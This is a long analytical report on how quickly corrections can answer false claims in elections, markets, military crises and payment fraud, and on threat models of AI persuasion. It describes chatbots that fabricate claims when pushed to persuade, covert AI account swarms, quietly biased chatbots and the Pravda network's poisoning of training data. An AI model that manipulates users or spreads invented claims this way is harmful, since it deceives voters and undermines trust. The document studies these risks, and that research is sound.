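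Warnings sometimes make people doubt genuine information too. Guo and colleagues cite a reanalysis of inoculation games which found that the games made people more sceptical without improving their judgement. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* notes that some lessons slightly reduce trust in ambiguous but real news. Clark and Lewandowsky's general reminder about deepfakes also made a genuine confession less convincing.

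The content of the warning may explain much of the difference. A reminder that deepfakes exist gives viewers reason to doubt real recordings as well as fakes, because it doesn't help them tell the two apart, while a fact about ballot envelopes casts doubt only on videos that get the envelopes wrong. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they briefed language models. Given only the list of persuasion strategies, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash became less likely to accept true claims and no better at rejecting false ones. It improved on both when the researchers added the reminder that persuasion doesn't prove a claim false.

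### Small effects and missed audiences

A warning with a small effect can still be worthwhile if it is cheap and reaches many people. Suppose that a Thursday warning in the invented city reached half of the 40,000 people who later heard the recording, and led one in twenty of those it reached to disbelieve the recording. That would be 1,000 people, a quarter as many as the newspaper's article convinced, but they would include early voters, whom the article reached too late.

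Reaching people is the harder problem. Carey and colleagues made participants stay on each page for at least ten seconds and reread an article if they failed a question about it, which no election office can do. In Scientific American's *Voting Integrity Messages Fight Misinformation in the Lab*, outside experts question how well such messages work in the real world. Three months later, Biddlestone and colleagues asked viewers whether they remembered the European campaign, and about 3% did, although it had run in only five of the 12 countries.

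In Carey and colleagues' experiments, the facts often had their largest effects on people who had been most misinformed, partly because the others had little left to learn. This suggests that the people most inclined to believe false claims are not necessarily the hardest to persuade, but getting the message to them is difficult. YouTube advertisements can reach people who would never seek out a fact-check, and a local election official may be more welcome than a national one.

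### When to warn before a vote

An election office needs to warn people at least twice, because the effect of a warning fades and some people vote early. It should explain its procedures shortly before the first people vote and again in the last week. In Texas in 2026, that would have meant a first message just before early voting opened on 19 October and another around 29 October, five days before election day. The ten-day gap is close to the one Maertens and colleagues used for their reminders.

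A warning about an expected claim should go out as soon as the evidence is good enough, because it has to reach people before the claim does. If a warning had taken ten hours to reach people, as the newspaper's article did, one issued on Friday afternoon would have come too late for most people who heard the recording that evening.

The last reminder could also warn voters that nobody may be able to check a weekend revelation before Sunday. This could create some of the suspicion that limits late fakes in Gratton and colleagues' model. It would also make voters doubt a true scandal that emerged late, so the reminder should say where the election office and local newspapers will post what they have confirmed.

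## Markets, military crises and payments, where the window is minutes or hours

Unlike the date of an election, the day a false headline will reach a trading floor isn't known in advance. Traders, military commanders and payment clerks may also act within minutes of hearing a claim, so even a fast correction can come too late. Their best protection is usually a delay before the action takes effect, or a second channel, meaning a source of information the deceiver doesn't control.

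### Three false reports and the stock market

At 1:07:50 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Baldauf and Mollner (2016), in *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck*, timed the reaction using a Toronto-listed fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The fund lost 0.95% in just over two minutes. At 1:10:02 an AP reporter tweeted that the agency had been hacked, and the price recovered as quickly as it had fallen. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* puts the brief loss in S&P 500 companies' value at $136.5 billion.

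On 22 May 2023, Twitter users shared a picture, probably made with AI, of smoke beside a building they said was the Pentagon. Business Today's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion sends jitters through stock markets* (2023) times two of the posts at 10:09 a.m. The S&P 500 fell about 0.3%, and AFP's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023) describes a ten-minute dip. Kertscher's *Fake photo used in claim that the Pentagon was attacked* reports that the local fire department denied the explosion just before 10:30, so prices had probably recovered before the denial. Traders could already see that the building in the picture wasn't the Pentagon. Snopes says only that the picture "may have caused" the dip, which is sensible caution because the dip was so small.

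The largest swing came on 7 April 2025, after days of falling prices caused by Donald Trump's new tariffs. That morning, the White House adviser Kevin Hassett gave a noncommittal answer on television about a possible 90-day pause. *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied* (Czopek, 2025) reports that prices began to climb at 10:09, and that at 10:11 a small account on X posted that Hassett had said Trump was considering a pause. An account with 850,000 followers repeated the claim two minutes later. Its owner told the *Wall Street Journal* that the market's movement had made the headline seem credible, so the rumour's effect on prices was taken as a sign that it was true. The television channel CNBC then showed the claim on screen, and Reuters published it, citing CNBC.

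CNBC reported the White House's denial at 10:33. By then, share values had swung by $2.4 trillion within ten minutes, according to NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market swings* (2025). Nobody has established where the false headline came from or whether anyone invented it deliberately. Two days later Trump announced a real 90-day tariff pause for most countries, and prices rose enough that even people who had bought at the peak of the false rally were in profit.

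| False report | Price movement | Time to a public denial | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House explosions, 2013 | About 1% down in just over 2 minutes | 2 minutes 12 seconds | About 2 minutes |
| Pentagon explosion, 2023 | About 0.3% down | About 20 minutes | Within about 10 minutes |
| Tariff pause, 2025 | More than 7% up | 22 minutes | Nearly all of the gain lost after the denial |

The denial times count from the first known post, except in the Pentagon case, where they count from the 10:09 posts. The only fake that probably involved AI had the smallest effect. The other two needed just a line of text, but one came from a trusted news agency's account and the other promised something investors badly wanted. Three cases can't prove a rule, but they suggest that a believable source matters more to traders than a realistic picture.

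### Why prices recover and individual traders may not

Share prices can fall even if most traders doubt the news. Suppose an attack on the White House would reduce prices by 5%, and traders think a report of one has a 20% chance of being true. Prices would then fall by 1%, a fifth of the full drop. If the report turns out to be true, they fall by another four percentage points, and if it is false, they return to where they started.

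*False News, Informational Efficiency, and Price Reversals* (Dugast and Foucault, 2014) uses a mathematical model to explain why traders act on news before checking it. A trader who checks a report before selling avoids the risk of acting on false news, but may miss the old price. When fast trading becomes cheaper, more people trade before checking, and sudden price movements that quickly reverse become more common. Prices also become more accurate on average, because most of the news is true.

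In the model, these reversals are most common when a source is moderately reliable, because traders ignore a source that is usually wrong and seldom have to reverse trades based on one that is almost always right. More false news therefore doesn't always lead to more reversals. A flood of AI fakes on social media could make markets calmer if traders stopped reacting to unconfirmed posts, much as voters' suspicion limits late fakes in Gratton and colleagues' model.

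A correction restores the price, but it doesn't undo the trades people made in the meantime. For example, an investor with $50,000 of shares may have a standing order to sell if the price falls 0.8%. A false report triggers the sale for $49,600, and three minutes later the same shares cost $50,000 again. The investor has lost $400, and the buyer has gained it. Carrier Management (2013) reports that such automatic orders added to the selling after the AP hack, while firms that normally stand ready to buy withdrew their offers.

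Most losses of this kind are small. In Fortune's *Tweet retreat* (2013), Eric Hunsader of the market-data firm Nanex compares them to "paper cuts" that fast traders inflict on slower ones, such as mutual funds. Baldauf and Mollner estimate that a faster firm in Toronto gained C$0.79 a second relative to a slower one, or about C$110 over the 140 seconds they studied. They valued these profits just before the hoax became known, so the figure doesn't show which firm was ahead after the recovery.

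Exchanges can cancel trades, but they usually do so only when the price was far out of line with the market. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and rebounded within about half an hour, exchanges cancelled only trades priced at least 60% away from their earlier level. People who had sold at a 10% or 20% loss had to accept the loss.

A share price may not fully recover either. In September 2008, a six-year-old article about United Airlines' bankruptcy reappeared online as if it were new. *Modeling the spread of fake news on Twitter* (2020) cites a study which found that the parent company's shares fell 76% within minutes, closed down 11% and stayed depressed for more than six days. The story may have reminded investors that the airline could go bankrupt again.

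Exchanges can also lengthen the window by pausing trading. In the United States, they suspend all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. None of the three false reports triggered this rule, because two caused smaller falls and the third caused a rise, which the rule doesn't cover. A 15-minute halt would have been long enough for the AP's correction but too short for the official denials in the other two cases. A more sensitive rule would halt trading after more false reports, but also after more true ones.

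### False statements in a military crisis

On 20 December 2016, a website called AWDNews published an invented quotation in which Israel's defence minister threatened Pakistan with nuclear destruction if it sent troops to Syria. RFE/RL reports that three days later Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry replied that nobody had made the threat. Dunya News' *Khawaja Asif makes nuclear threat against Israel* dates that denial to 24 December and notes that the man quoted, Moshe Ya'alon, had resigned in May.

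Asif's aides had three days to look up who Israel's defence minister was, so lack of time doesn't explain the mistake. The mistake was also easy to reverse. According to *Fake News, Real Consequences*, by the American nuclear security organisation NTI, Asif deleted the tweet and the incident passed. But NTI worries about a repeat during a real crisis.

In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought for four days. On 8 May, a video appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video* found that several Indian outlets, including the *Times of India*, reported the admission as fact before withdrawing or rewriting their stories. The forger had added what was probably an AI-generated voice to footage of a press conference from the previous December. Chatterjee (2025) published a fact-check,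 *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, on the afternoon of 9 May, with confirmation from the forensic expert Hany Farid.

A day is quick for a fact-check, but this conflict lasted only four days. A faster check might not have helped much. Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* quotes a journalists' group which complained that several outlets had ignored even the Indian government's corrections of false footage. People who believe their side is winning may press their government to keep fighting, or may make it easier for the government to stop, but nobody has shown that this video had either effect.

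Fakes were more common in the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran in late February 2026. Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) describes fabricated satellite images and synthetic statements that often reached millions of people. On 19 March, one version of the rumour about Benjamin Netanyahu's death included the name of a new Israeli prime minister and the accusation that governments were using AI to hide the death (Ayon and Hosen, 2026, *AI fakes and recycled footage fuel disinformation surge*). In a crisis, a false report like this could leave an opponent unsure who commands the other side's forces.

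Governments also use synthetic media. Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reports that Netanyahu's official account posted a video in which he urged Iranians, in Farsi, to overthrow their government. He doesn't speak Farsi, and the audio was AI-generated, but the message did come from his office. A detector that correctly identified the voice as synthetic could therefore have misled anyone who wanted to know whether Israel had made the appeal, and checking which account posted the video would have been more useful.

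No fake is publicly known to have changed a military decision in any of these cases, although a government that made such a mistake might well keep it secret.

### Ten minutes to decide

A nuclear missile launched from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take half that. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information and decide. NTI gives 18 to 28 minutes, but that includes the time warning crews need to identify the attack and commanders need to explain the options. Of the three denials in the market cases, only the AP reporter's would have come within 10 minutes.

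Nuclear warning systems therefore rely on sensors rather than on anyone checking a statement or a video. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the American requirement for "dual phenomenology", or two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. If each kind of sensor wrongly showed an attack on one day in 1,000, and their errors were unrelated, both would do so on the same day about once in a million days.

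Checking a second source doesn't help if both sources share an origin. Someone who saw the tariff headline on X, CNBC and Reuters had seen one unsupported claim three times. An independent check worked in November 1979, when data from a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes.

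The standard of proof is lower for shorter-range missiles, which leave less time. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines the US military's warning rules from 2011, some of which may since have changed. Under these rules, warnings of an attack on the United States must be unambiguous. The rules allow more false alarms about missiles aimed at forces in a region, because those forces need to take cover quickly. In peacetime, operators must take two separate actions to send a regional warning, which reduces accidental releases. In a crisis, when a false alarm is most dangerous, the local commander can reduce this to one action, which may weaken that protection.

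The best reason to doubt that a deepfake could start a nuclear war is that it can't make a radar show a missile, but it could change how a leader interprets a false alarm. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack today, and an alarm is 1,000 times as likely during an attack as at other times. An alarm should then raise the leader's estimate to only about 1%. If a fake video of the rival ordering an attack had already raised the estimate to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm would raise it to about 50%.

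The numbers are invented, but they show why sensors alone don't provide enough reassurance. The Congressional Research Service reports the argument that a president would be unlikely to read ambiguous warnings as an all-out attack. But how a president reads a warning depends partly on what the president already expects, and a fake could affect those expectations hours or days before the alarm.

A leader may also have more time than the missile's flight suggests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who can start nuclear war* describes the dispute over the American option to launch while an attack is still on its way. Critics say the option leaves only minutes to decide, which makes a mistake more likely. Defenders reply that a president does not have to use it, because enough American weapons would survive to retaliate later. Submarines at sea, for example, let a president wait to see whether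 any missiles land.

Waiting is harder for a country that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in a first strike. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan also have less warning, because missiles between them travel a shorter distance. A well-timed fake is therefore probably more dangerous there than between the United States and Russia. Direct contact gives the two sides a second channel, and in May 2025 the Indian and Pakistani armies' heads of operations agreed by telephone to stop firing.

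### The Arup video call

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction that seemed to come from the chief financial officer. The employee suspected a scam but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the officer and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office. The episode lasted about a week.

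The call seemed to confirm the message, but the fraudsters controlled both. The fraud would probably have failed if the employee had phoned the financial officer before the first transfer, using a number from the company's directory. Wu and colleagues recommend this kind of independent confirmation before any consequential decision. Calling a number given in the suspicious message doesn't provide it, since the fraudster may answer.

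Asking a caller a question can sometimes verify their identity as well as calling them back. In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received calls from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. The check took seconds and didn't require anyone to analyse the voice.

### Recovering or delaying a payment

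Once a victim has sent money to a fraudster, the chance of getting it back depends largely on how soon the banks hear about the fraud. An FBI team asks banks to freeze these payments. In 2024, the team intervened in about 3,000 cases involving $848 million, and banks froze 66% of the money, down from 71% in 2023.

These rates are too optimistic for fraud in general. They cover only the cases the team took up, which probably include many that victims reported quickly. Banks also don't always return frozen money to the victim. The US Treasury's financial crime office says recovery is most successful when victims report a transfer within 24 hours. Many victims don't know by then that anything is wrong.

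A bank can allow more time to catch a fraud by holding the payment. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment for up to 72 hours beyond the usual limit, which is the end of the next business day. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and must need the time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police.

Suppose a forged invoice reaches a company at 2 p.m. on Monday. A clerk pays it at 3 p.m., the money arrives within seconds, and the thieves have moved it on by 3:30. The window is an hour and a half. The real supplier phones about its missing money at 2 p.m. on Wednesday, so the correction delay is 48 hours. A 72-hour hold on the payment would extend the window to 73.5 hours, leaving the company time to cancel it.

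The hold helps only if the bank suspects fraud, and it also delays honest customers. If one held payment in ten is fraudulent, nine honest customers wait for each fraud the bank stops, and one of them may be trying to complete a house purchase. The British rules therefore require the bank to tell the customer about the delay and cover any interest or charges it causes.

The bank also has to contact the right person. If Arup's bank had held the first transfer and phoned the employee who ordered it, the employee would probably have confirmed it, because the video call had been convincing. A call to a second manager would have worked better. With individual customers, the bank may have no one else to call, and some customers insist on paying even after their bank warns them. In 2025, Singapore passed a law for such cases that lets the police order banks to restrict a suspected victim's account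 for up to 30 days.

Checking a message through a second channel is usually less disruptive than a delay, but somebody has to set up the channel beforehand. A clerk needs the correct phone number before the forged invoice arrives, and two armies need a working line to each other before fighting starts. Voters can rarely use either protection. Officials will seldom postpone an election for three days while a reporter checks a recording, and hardly any voters can phone the candidate, so voters depend on a newspaper or election office they already trust to contact the candidate for them.

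## How timing enters threat models of AI persuasion

A newspaper or an election office can answer a false claim only if it learns of the claim in time and has people free to check it. A threat model of AI persuasion should therefore describe how a deceiver might prevent a timely answer. The deceiver could release a single fake late, release a flood of claims, or use chatbots or coordinated accounts to persuade people privately over weeks or months.

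| Pattern | What prevents a correction | Effect on the timing condition |
|---|---|---|
| Single late fake | Too little time | The window, *T* − *r*, is short |
| Flood of claims | Too few checkers | Checking time, *c*, grows as claims wait their turn |
| Slow private persuasion | Nothing public to check | Notice, *n*, may never come, so checking never starts |

Faster checking helps against a late fake or a flood, but not against a conversation that no checker has seen. A deceiver can also combine the patterns. In the invented city, the forger could have sent reporters a dozen decoys on Friday and released the recording on Saturday, while they were still checking the decoys.

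A flood of fake content may also tire readers. Loth and colleagues asked 504 people to judge whether news texts were real or fake. Participants' accuracy on fake news was 71.2% over their first ten texts and 60.9% over their 21st to 30th. This is weak evidence of fatigue, because the average participant judged fewer than five texts. The later figure comes from the few who continued, who may have differed from the others from the start.

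### How much chatbots change opinions

Two large studies published in 2025 measured how much a conversation with a chatbot changes political opinions. The first, by Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues, tested chatbots that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 US citizens took part before the 2024 presidential election, knowing that the AI would try to persuade them. They rated their preference between the candidates on a 100-point scale before and after exchanging three rounds of messages with a chatbot.

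*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

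The largest shift came among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. This fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that campaign messages work better when voters have no party label to rely on. But a shift on a preference scale doesn't necessarily change a vote, since somebody who moves from 20 to 24 out of 100 still prefers the other candidate.

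The second study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covered policies instead of candidates. The researchers collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged nine minutes and moved opinions by a mean of 9.4 points compared with no persuasive conversation. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

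*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Tailoring also made little difference in the British experiments, where giving the models personal information added less than one point. The British study found a larger advantage for conversation, and it is probably the better guide on that question because it was large enough to detect differences that a smaller study could miss.

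Newer models can be more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Its advantage came from speed and volume. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, it tied with debaters who had practised against it.

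A covert operation could therefore replace skilled staff with software, at least for text conversations, though it would still have to find people willing to talk.

### Many claims, some of them false

The chatbots persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. In the 2025 British study, telling the chatbots to provide facts and evidence raised the average shift from 8.3 to 10.6 points and worked better than telling them to use stories or appeal to moral values.

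When models made more claims, the claims were often less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, then an advanced OpenAI model, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points. In those conditions, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, suspects that a model pushed for more facts runs out of true ones and starts making things up.

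However, the false claims may be a by-product. When the researchers told one large model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A careful persuader could therefore rely on true claims and leave out contrary evidence. Even someone who read the full transcript might then find little to correct.

People seldom notice when a claim they hear is false. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". In a private conversation, the listener may be the only person who could alert a fact-checker.

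Private persuasion escapes correction mainly because fact-checkers never see the conversations. If they had the transcripts, checking the claims would be a smaller problem. The unrestricted AI in the 2026 experiments made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, so 1,000 conversations would contain about 37,000, too many for any newsroom to check by hand. But an AI model with web search rated 466,769 claims for the 2025 study, and its ratings of a sample agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

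### Why lasting effects weaken the case for waiting

A forger delays a public claim partly to avoid scrutiny and partly because most campaign messages lose their effect within days. Both reasons are weaker for a private conversation, because fact-checkers are unlikely to see it and its effect lasts longer.

| Experiment | Shift right after the conversation | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential candidates, 2024 | 2–3 points | About a third after a month |
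| British policy issues, 2025 study | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% after a month, for GPT-4o |
| British policy issues, 2026 study | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |

The American result comes from *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both 2025 studies. For the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 answered. By then, the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

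If an advertisement's effect halves every four days, as Hill and colleagues estimated for a presidential race, about 0.6% of it remains after 30 days. An advertisement shown on the eve of the vote would have about 180 times as much influence on polling day as one shown a month earlier. For a conversation that keeps 40% of its effect over the same period, the ratio is only 2.5. An operation would therefore gain from starting a month earlier if that let it hold three times as many conversations, and it would also reach people who vote early.

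How long persuasion lasts also affects how much defenders gain from stopping an operation early. Suppose an operation starts 60 days before a vote and holds 1,000 conversations a day until investigators shut it down after 30 days. If a quarter of the effect survives until polling day on average, those 30,000 conversations have as much influence as 7,500 held on the last day. If the effect faded like that of an advertisement, they would equal only about 35. When persuasion lasts, shutting down the accounts isn't enough, and somebody would also have to notify the people who had the conversations.

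Most of the effect disappears within months, so timing still matters. A patient operation might do best by talking to people early and again shortly before the vote.

A chatbot can also ask people to act immediately, in which case it hardly matters whether the persuasion lasts. In the last of the 2026 experiments, an AI encouraged people to give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. It raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. But people had already made the first donations, and if the charity had been a fraud, the window for correction would have been a few minutes.

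### Coordinated AI accounts

Private persuasion can also reach people who haven't chosen to talk to a chatbot. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of groups of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals, adapt to people's responses and need little human supervision. Such a swarm could join online communities and spend months changing what their members say and believe.

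The posts would be public, but they would mislead readers about who was posting. If 500 accounts each say they are tired of a candidate, a fact-checker has no false statement to refute. The posts give the false impression that 500 separate people hold this view, which matters because people often adjust their opinions to what others around them seem to think. Only evidence that one operator controls the accounts would correct that impression.

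Evidence of coordination may take longer to find with AI swarms than it did with older bots. Investigators usually look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, such as by posting the same text at the same moment. A swarm could vary its language and posting times. Schroeder and colleagues note that a politician or journalist harassed by a swarm may have withdrawn from public life before anyone distinguishes the campaign from real criticism.

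Long-established accounts could also make a late fake more dangerous. The false videos about James Talarico reached a large audience only after influential users shared them. An operator with thousands of trusted accounts could reach much of that audience at once, and so would lose fewer viewers by waiting until the last weekend before the election.

The operations OpenAI described in 2026 seem to have depended on people much more than a swarm would. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from automated botnets and from invented personas that people direct, and the known cases look most like directed personas. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a Chinese operation with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to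 automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms, a step towards less human work.

In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reported on a Russian operation it called "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one it called "Bogus Bylines". The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They recruited locals, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for and wrote much of the centre's material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

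Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The operators also posted AI-written comments in bulk on social media, but these seem to have attracted little attention.

Both operations show how long it can take to detect a campaign. The Iranian personas became more active after the war with Iran began in late February, so they were probably operating at least seven months before OpenAI's announcement. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that nobody had previously attributed the Russian campaigns to Russia, and that the operators gave themselves away partly by using ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. An AI company can find such evidence only if the operators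 use its service. The Chinese operation also ran AI models on its own computers, where no outside company could see its prompts.

### The difficulty of finding an audience

Sceptics such as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in their review for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that a deceiver's main difficulty is still finding an audience. In their account, demand limits how far misinformation spreads, so deceivers mostly reach people who already agree with them, and opponents are very hard to convince however polished the fake is.

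They also point to the poor record of earlier predictions. Commentators expected a wave of AI misinformation after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in 2019, after Meta released LLaMA in 2023, and after phones gained AI image editors in 2024. In 1912, similar worries about retouched photographs led to a bill in the US Senate that would have made it a crime to edit a photograph without the subject's consent.

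In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the related argument that most people see little misinformation even though plenty is available, that deceivers could already make convincing content without AI, and that tailoring messages to individuals has limited effects. The 2025 British study supports the last claim.

The chatbot experiments have a similar weakness, because the researchers paid people to take part. Outside a study, voters see competing messages and can ignore the chatbot. Rand calls getting people to engage with one "a high bar to clear". Suppose an operation invites a million voters to chat, 1% accept, and 5% of those change their vote. That is 500 votes, fewer than the roughly 1,300 that ordinary campaign contact would change among a million people. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness,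 so the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

These objections explain the known cases well. The Iranian articles reached readers through real news outlets, while the mass comments went largely unnoticed. The best-known Russian campaign before generative AI also had trouble reaching a wide audience. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of its 2016 Twitter activity, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout.

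Opponents may be easier to persuade than the market argument implies. In the 2026 British experiments, 48% of participants who initially opposed a position supported it after discussing it with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after discussing it with a person. But the positions were on policy, where opinions are usually less fixed than party loyalty, and the American candidate experiment found much smaller shifts. Kapoor and Narayanan say their argument fits best in polarised, close races where both parties can already reach voters, so it may be weaker for a referendum on an unfamiliar question.

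Another reply is that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week, and some ask about politics. A company that quietly trained its popular chatbot to favour one side would already have an audience. Outsiders can also try to influence these chatbots' answers by planting material for AI systems to read. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit and seems intended mainly for the programs that collect text for language models.

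In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive in arguing against people's misconceptions about economics when they saw it as politically biased. News that a chatbot has a hidden agenda could thus weaken its influence even if nobody published the conversations. But ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus of economists, so an accusation of bias can also make people less likely to give up a false belief.

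The case for scepticism about AI persuasion is strongest for covert accounts, which start without an audience, and weakest for a biased chatbot that millions of people already consult. Counting fake accounts or viral posts would not reveal the chatbot's bias.

### Persuasion in developers' safety frameworks

AI developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and define when a model needs stronger safeguards. These frameworks differ on whether they include persuasion. In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks and graded models partly by comparing their content with human writing. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse, such as the one behind the October 2026 report.

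In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but none for persuasion.

None of these thresholds depends on how long an operation would run before being detected or how long a correction would take. The closest is a condition in OpenAI's 2025 framework, under which the company tracks an ability only if the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". A fake that decided an election after being released just before the vote would arguably meet that condition, because nobody can take back the votes. But the framework also requires harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars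 in damage, and the harm from a stolen election is hard to measure in those terms.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* assesses the risk of AI manipulation by how much it changes beliefs and how common it is. It concludes that AI-generated content can persuade as well as human writing in experiments, and that real-world use for manipulation is documented but not widespread. That comparison is already out of date for text conversations, where AI is now more persuasive than experts. The low number of known cases is hard to interpret without an estimate of how long a covert operation usually goes unnoticed.

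### What a threat model with a time dimension would need to measure

The first measurement is the time from an operation's start until somebody able to act notices it. Known cases give a biased average because they exclude operations that nobody has found. Simulations could avoid this bias. Schroeder and colleagues propose releasing AI agents into artificial social networks to test detectors, and researchers could record how long each simulated operation runs before the detectors find it. Suppose the detectors find six of ten operations within a 30-day test, after an average of 12 days. Reporting 12 days as the time to detection would be misleading, because the detectors had not found the other four operations when the test ended.

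For public claims, the model also needs to separate checking time from delivery time and include how many claims a checking desk receives and completes each day. Most existing studies report total delays, which can't show whether a faster checker, a larger staff or a more prominent notice would help most.

For private persuasion, researchers would need to measure the effect on the same people after a day, a week and a month. Existing follow-up studies measure it right after the conversation and then not again until a month or more later, so they miss the days when most of the fading may happen. A model of a late campaign depends on how much the effect fades in those days.

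Schroeder and colleagues also want AI companies to submit their models to standard persuasion "stress-tests". These would be more useful if they recorded what happens when participants are free to leave. In the 2025 British study, participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average. However, they had already signed up for a paid study, and nobody knows how many voters would answer a political chatbot's first message without being paid.

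The effect of late disclosure is the least studied quantity in these threat models. If investigators find a covert chatbot and tell its users that it was working for a foreign government, the users may return to their earlier opinions, or they may keep their new ones because the arguments still seem good. An experiment could test this by revealing the persuader's purpose to some participants a week after the conversation and to others a month after. Without such a test, researchers can estimate when an operation would stop gaining influence, but not how much of its influence would remain.

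## Fast public answers from officials, platforms and AI companies

Some institutions can answer a false claim within hours because they hold the facts, have intelligence about who is behind it, or control the place where it appeared. If someone claims that ballots were destroyed, the county can check its own ballots, while a reporter has to phone the county and wait for a reply.

| Institution | What it can do in hours | What it usually can't do |
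|---|---|---|
| Election office | Confirm facts about ballots, polling places and who is standing | Say whether a private accusation is true |
| Intelligence agency | Link the claim to a known operation | Publish its evidence |
| Platform | Remove or label the post, and notify people who saw it | Reach copies on other networks |
| AI developer | Check whether its own tools made the file | Rule out other developers' tools |

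In the invented city, checking took 20 hours. If the company whose software cloned the candidate's voice had recognised the file within two hours, the correction delay would have fallen from 35 hours to 17. Even if the forger had waited until 8 p.m. on Saturday to release it, the correction would have reached listeners by 1 p.m. on Sunday, seven hours before the polls closed. But the newspaper would have had to guess which company to ask, and the company would have needed somebody on duty that weekend.

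### The American statements of 2024

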